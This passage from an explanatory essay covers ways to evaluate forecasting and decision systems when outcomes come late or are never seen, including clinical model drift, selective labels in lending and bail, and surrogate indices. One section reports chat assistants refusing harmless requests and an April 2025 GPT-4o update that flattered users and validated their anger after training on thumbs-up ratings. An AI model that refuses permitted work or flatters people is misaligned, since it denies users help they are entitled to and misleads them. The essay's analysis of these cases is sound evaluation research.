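Here an early evaluation favors skill, while a late one makes hedging look good. A later evaluation measures the neglected model's forecasts more accurately but is a worse guide to what the model could do, because, as the last two rows of the table show, recalibration from recent outcomes puts the discriminating model back in front, whereas the constant forecast has nothing more to gain.

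A hospital that has to choose between models after a few months should therefore put most weight on discrimination, provided it can recalibrate the chosen model regularly. A small lead in calibration may be gone within a year or two. If the hospital cannot update the model, calibration matters more, and so does any sign that the illness is becoming rarer.

Drift also changes how cautious a model is. If doctors order a test for everyone the model puts above a 15% risk, the unrecalibrated model in the example still sends a quarter of patients for testing, although their actual risk is now only 8%. Anyone watching the false alarms would think the model had become worse at ranking patients by risk, when its estimates had only become too high.

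A few months may also be too short to measure discrimination. With 50 ill patients among 650, a model whose true c-statistic is 0.75 could easily score anywhere from 0.67 to 0.83. Two models would have to differ a lot before the hospital could be confident which was better.

### When discrimination falls as well

Recent work supports the general pattern, but much of it tests models in new places instead of at later dates. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports on a 2026 model for thyroid cancer patients. When the researchers tried it on patients from elsewhere, it still ranked them very well, with an AUC close to 0.90, but the outcome occurred in only 61% as many patients as it had forecast. Its *calibration slope* was 0.304. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means that the forecasts are too extreme, with high risks overestimated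 and low risks underestimated. These errors made the model's percentages close to useless for deciding whom to treat.

The type of model may affect how fast it drifts. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while models built from decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. These departures from 1 are mild, and recalibration would fix most of them, but they suggest that a flexible model's early lead can partly come from forecasts that are more extreme than later data justify.

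*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier review that found a drop in discrimination when researchers tested kidney-injury models outside the hospitals that built them. But it also describes an intensive care model that kept an AUROC above 0.80 in later patients and in other places. It reports that studies in this area have seldom measured calibration.

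A fall in discrimination is more serious, because adjusting the percentages cannot repair it. It also undermines the advice to choose a model by its early discrimination. A model may discriminate well in its first months by relying on a local habit, such as which patients a particular ward tests, and then do worse when the habit changes.

Using a model can itself cause the decline. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, the plan for a study of T-MACS, a tool for assessing suspected heart attacks, argues that both calibration and discrimination are likely to worsen once doctors act on the forecasts. If they treat the patients the model flags and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and useful warnings look like false alarms. Some of what researchers call drift may therefore be the result of successful treatment, and they cannot tell how much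 from the outcomes alone.

### Chat assistants that change their minds about refusing

Some chat assistants have come to refuse requests more often over time, and others less often. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. Of 100 questions that a model ought to decline, GPT-4 directly answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while the share that GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2% to 8%.

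Those figures make the June version of GPT-4 look safer, and it was also harder to trick with a prompt designed to get around its rules. But it had also become much less willing to answer harmless questions. It answered 97.6% of the questions in a public opinion survey in March and only 22.1% in June. OpenAI may have wanted this, since many people would prefer a chatbot not to take sides on politics. Still, most of the change could have come from a general reluctance to answer.

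OR-Bench found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused more than 57% of the benchmark's harmless requests. Later versions refused far fewer, but the January 2024 version also refused only 62% of the harmful requests. OpenAI had fixed the over-refusal largely by making the model less cautious. By contrast, OR-Bench found that later versions in the GPT-4 family became safer while still refusing few harmless requests, which requires better judgment.

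Developers have described similar adjustments themselves. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused requests unnecessarily because they misunderstood the context. In February 2025, it announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. That figure does not measure how many harmful requests each version refused.

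The measurements in this history cannot show that early caution gave way to skill as evidence came in, because different models answered the same questions and every answer was scored immediately. They record what developers changed, but not whether an early verdict on one version later proved correct.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

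OpenAI later said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Among other changes, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it.

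The chatbot here is like the lender whose loans have not yet gone bad. Users approve of an answer within seconds, but the harm from following bad advice comes later, and the company may never learn of it. If the model praises every business plan, users can't use its praise to tell which plans are good.

The case is weaker as evidence about timing. Three days is a short period, and the complaints may have come quickly because millions of people were suddenly using the model, rather than because harm had built up. OpenAI did not publish approval figures for the same users after a day and after a month, which would be needed to test whether the date of measurement mattered. The choice of metric also mattered, since asking people whether they like a reply is different from asking whether it is true.

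Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could confirm this, and it relied on the favourable numbers. A longer trial might have caught the problem, but a better measure might have caught it on the first day.

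## Study designs for outcomes that arrive late or are never seen

Even in a longer trial, too few questions may be settled to tell two systems apart, or the outcomes may arrive long after someone has to choose between them. Some outcomes are never seen, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

### How many forecasts are enough

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) worked out how many forecasts it takes to show that an AI system predicts better than a betting market. Their contest collects forecasts on Polymarket questions and compares each one with the market price at the deadline. A system's *edge* is the market's average Brier score minus the system's.

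Suppose the market's probability for an event is b, the system's is p, and the outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The question then contributes (b − x)² − (p − x)² to the system's edge. Changing x from 0 to 1 shifts this contribution by 2(p − b), so if the event's true probability is q, the contribution has variance 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true edge, and accepts a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. For an edge of α, this requires about

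n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α²

forecasts, where 6.18 comes from the bell curve. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that the events are even chances and that the system's forecasts are 15 percentage points from the market price. The formula then becomes 0.139/α², which gives 348 settled forecasts for an edge of 0.02 and about 1,390 for an edge of 0.01.

The fourfold increase assumes that the forecasts of the system with the smaller edge differ from the market price by as much as the other system's do. If a system's probabilities are correct wherever they differ from the market's, its edge equals its average squared distance from the price. A system with half the edge would then stay closer to the price, so its results would vary less and it would need only about twice as many forecasts, roughly 620 instead of 310.

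The paper's leaderboard uses the names of real models as placeholders for simulated agents. The best agent had an edge of 0.0049 after about 350 forecasts, with a standard error of 0.0036, so luck could explain it. For a 15-point gap between the agent and the market, the formula gives about 5,800 forecasts to detect an edge that small. The simulated standard error implies about 1,200, because the agent stayed closer to the market.

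These figures assume that the questions are independent. Each round of the contest has about seven questions, and if the differences within a round had a correlation of 0.2, the number of forecasts needed would rise from 348 to about 770. Related questions also limit what researchers can learn from ForecastBench's 50-day wait.

Comparing systems on the same questions removes much of the noise, since a surprising outcome worsens both scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with a 10% base rate, the informed forecaster's advantage over the constant one was 0.0156. An evaluator would need about 310 questions to detect that advantage if both forecasters answered the same ones, but about 2,300 per forecaster if each answered a separate random set.

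### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because the decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes, or "labels", anyone sees. A closely related problem in medicine is verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients then receive a definitive diagnosis.

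D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that wanted to automate decisions on small loans. If the software would have rejected someone the loan officers had approved, the company could check whether that person repaid. But it had no repayment records for applicants the software would have approved and the officers had rejected, because they never received loans. Out of 100 such applicants, anywhere from none to all might have defaulted.

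A company can therefore fully score a stricter system from its old records, but can only give a range for a more lenient one. It might choose the stricter system for that reason alone, even if the lenient one is better at selecting borrowers.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The same obstacle arose there, because the data included crimes only by defendants the judges had released.

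Differences in how many people judges release offer a way around the problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), the paper that introduced the term, proposes a method called *contraction*. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. The algorithm then jails those it ranks as riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's.

Suppose the lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them failed to return to court. A stricter judge released 700 of 1,000, and 70 failed to return. The algorithm jails the 200 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. If 65 of those 200 had failed to return, the algorithm's 700 releases include 55 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 70. Its lower failure count cannot be due to caution, because both released the same number of people. This is equivalent to comparing error-against-coverage curves at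 a single level of coverage.

The paper applies contraction to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method requires the judges to have had similar cases, as they would if the court assigned cases at random. It can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%. It also somewhat favors the algorithm, because the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail even if the algorithm would have released them.

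### A trial in which judges still decide

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can compare two ways of deciding even if many outcomes remain unknown. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. In randomly selected hearings, the judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score.

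A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly. But random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would behave well, so that number cancels out when we subtract one group's errors from the other's.

For example, there might be 1,000 defendants in each group, of whom an unknown number G would behave well if released without bail:

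| | Released without bail | Behaved badly | Behaved well | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 750 | 150 | 600 | 150 + (G − 600) |
| Judge with recommendation | 700 | 110 | 590 | 110 + (G − 590) |

The judges with recommendations make 30 fewer errors, whatever G is. They avoid 40 bad releases but needlessly require bail from ten more people. If one needless bail requirement is more than four times as bad as one bad release, the judges without recommendations do better. The comparison therefore includes the harm done by caution, even though nobody knows which ten people were needlessly required to post bail.

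In the real trial, an interim analysis of 1,891 hearings found that the recommendations did not significantly change the judges' error rate. The risk score was harsher than the judges and, on its own, would have made more errors in predicting both missed court dates and new violent crime. In particular, it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

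This design does not require releasing defendants at random or letting software decide. But because the software made no decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed alone. The design also assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant about the score and that changed the defendant's behavior.

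### Approving some rejected cases at random

A more direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the cases a system would decline. If a lender approves 5% of them, each of those approvals counts as twenty cases in the evaluation.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used a set of randomly approved loans to test scoring models on the full range of applicants. They explain that testing only on accepted customers makes a model look better than it is, because the riskiest applicants are missing. They also developed a method to estimate the missing outcomes, and found that using it to set the acceptance rate could raise profits by about 8%.

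Random approval costs money because more of the loans default. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 loans that the German lender Kreditech granted without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of normally accepted loans. If 10% of normally accepted loans default, a sample of this size would contain about 140 extra defaults.

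A small sample may also miss a rare outcome. The selective assistant in the clinic left 900 patients unflagged, ten of them ill. If the clinic examined 90 of those patients at random, it would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

Random release is unacceptable where a mistake could cause serious and irreversible harm. A lender can budget for bad loans, but a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to collect better data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that some groups never appear in the data. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. They suggest treating a decision as correct if experts consistently agree on it. This provides labels for the missing cases, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

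The same limit applies to AI refusals. A developer could answer a random 1% of the requests about tax or home repairs that its model would otherwise refuse, but it shouldn't do so with requests about biological weapons. Experts could privately review the model's answers to the weapons requests, as in a safety test, but they would not learn what the people asking would have done with them.

### Judging every case at the same age

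When outcomes do arrive, an evaluation on a single calendar date can mix old cases with new ones. Suppose 2% of loans default within six months and 8% within two years. If half of a system's loans are six months old and half are two years old, its default rate is 5%. An equally good system whose loans are all six months old has a rate of 2%. With a *fixed follow-up period*, the evaluator judges every loan at the same age, such as six months, when both systems have a rate of 2%.

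De-Arteaga and colleagues used a fixed period in a study of calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. For every call that staff decided to investigate, the data include whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days. If not, the outcome is a definite "no" for that period, even if a placement followed later. Date-by-date forecasts work the same way.

The main drawback is that the evaluator has to wait for the newest cases to reach the chosen age. A short period also misses loans that go bad later. No waiting period reveals the outcomes of calls that staff chose not to investigate.

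### Short-term stand-ins for long-term results

Companies often have to decide before the long-term results arrive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Experiments on these platforms typically last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

A *surrogate index*, a method developed by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, predicts a long-term outcome from early measurements, such as visits in the first two weeks. The evaluator first uses older data to learn how the early measurements relate to the long-term outcome. In a new experiment, the evaluator uses the same measurements to predict each person's long-term outcome and compares the average prediction for each version.

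*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, the experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. Second, the relationship between early and late results must be the same in the old data and the new experiment. Third, once we know a person's early measurements, knowing which version they used must not help us predict the late result, so the early measurements have to capture every route by which the version affects it.

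Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 Netflix experiments covering 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict each user's average over 63 days. Launch decisions based on the index matched those based on the full results about 95% of the time. Of the versions selected using the index, 79% were worth launching according to the full results, and these made up 65% of all the versions worth launching. None of the selected versions was significantly harmful in the full results.

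The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because these percentages together imply that only about one version in ten deserved to be launched. A rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the full results about 90% of the time. The 63-day average is also easier to predict because it includes the first 14 days. The 65% is more useful because it shows that the quicker test missed about a third of the improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for this by running 53% more experiments, which the shorter tests would leave room for.

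In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), with at least a month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers based on their revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably improve on existing practice.

The method fails if caution has a benefit that the early measurements miss. Sigerson and colleagues describe several experiments on content quality in which the early and late results pointed in opposite directions:

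| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |
| Facebook switched off some quality filters, including one for clickbait | Impressions were up about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |

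An index based on early activity would have scored the less selective version higher each time. People may open an irrelevant notification today but pay less attention to notifications next month, and this month's activity doesn't reflect that loss of trust.

These reversals may partly reflect longer use, as in long chatbot studies. They also don't show whether the benefit came from caution or skill. To find out, Facebook would need another group that received equally few notifications, with the notifications chosen at random. If that group also became more active, the benefit came from sending fewer notifications, not from choosing them well.

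Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most workshop participants did not consider them a widespread problem, and Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. But the participants named content quality as an exception, and an AI system that filters or declines requests makes a similar change. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have a similar problem, but give no chatbot results.

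In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adapt the surrogate index to language models. They use an AI judge's score as the cheap early measurement, from which they predict a better but more expensive rating of the same answer. They learn the relationship between the two from one model's answers. For every other model, they collect a small number of expensive ratings to check whether the predictions are right on average.

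They tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot, including one designed to be unhelpful. Using expensive ratings for only 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. Its predictions were accurate for the ordinary versions. The unhelpful version's true ratings averaged 0.31 below the predictions, and the check detected this error.

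An evaluator could use the same check on an overly cautious assistant whose polite refusals get high scores from the AI judge. However, the expensive ratings in this experiment came from GPT-5, which rated the answers and not their later effects. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap score can stand in for a better one, but not whether an early score can stand in for a late outcome.

### A plan for the clinic

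The clinic described at the beginning could combine several of these designs. Suppose it receives 4,000 patients' records in one week, and 200 of the patients are in the early stage of the illness. Both assistants read every record. As before, the cautious assistant flags nobody, while the selective one flags 10% of patients, or 400 people, 160 of whom are ill.

The clinic also holds a lottery that flags 400 patients at random. The lottery provides a comparison that flags as many patients as the selective assistant but has no skill. About 360 of its picks will be patients the selective assistant did not flag, so it also serves as a random check for missed illness. The lottery is acceptable here if an unnecessary examination does little harm.

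Before the trial, the clinic sets the penalties at one point for a false alarm and ten for a missed illness. It also freezes both assistants so that no update can change them. It examines everyone flagged by either assistant or picked by the lottery, and judges every patient's case 30 days and 365 days after the assistants read the record. If either assistant or the lottery finds an ill patient, any of the others that missed that person gets the ten-point penalty.

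The table shows the expected results, assuming that the examination detects every case and that half of the remaining ill patients develop symptoms within the year:

| Penalty points (lower is better) | Cautious | Selective | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, counting only false alarms | 0 | 240 | 380 |
| One month, under the plan | 1,640 | 280 | 1,820 |
| One year, under the plan | 1,820 | 460 | 2,000 |
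| When every outcome is known | 2,000 | 640 | 2,180 |

The plan produces the right ranking after one month. The selective assistant leads the cautious one by 1,360 points in each of the last three rows, because patients whom neither flagged add the same penalty to both. The lottery does worse than flagging nobody, so the selective assistant's advantage must come from choosing the right patients.

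About 210 patients would be enough to tell these two assistants apart, but a trial this large would help with a closer comparison. Suppose two assistants each flag 100 patients in every 1,000, and 40 of those flagged by the first are ill, compared with 36 of those flagged by the second. If the assistants disagree about eight ill patients and twenty healthy ones in every 1,000, the clinic would need about 2,600 patients to detect the difference.

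The one-year results give a better estimate of how many ill patients everyone missed. After a month, the clinic can use only the lottery and will find about four ill people among the 360 extra patients it examines. From so few cases, the clinic might estimate that the selective assistant missed anywhere from 10 to 80 people, when the true number is 40.

The ten-point penalty is based on the assumption that finding the illness early improves patients' health, but neither date shows whether it does. To test this, the clinic would have to randomly assign some flagged patients to go without the examination, as the MRI trial does with its extra scan. The clinic could justify this only if doctors did not already know that the examination helps.

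In the twelfth month, the clinic gives the same frozen assistants a new batch of 4,000 records. If the ranking for the first batch changes between the 30-day and 365-day scores, the change is due to outcomes that arrived after day 30. If the two batches' 30-day rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the patients or their treatment have changed.
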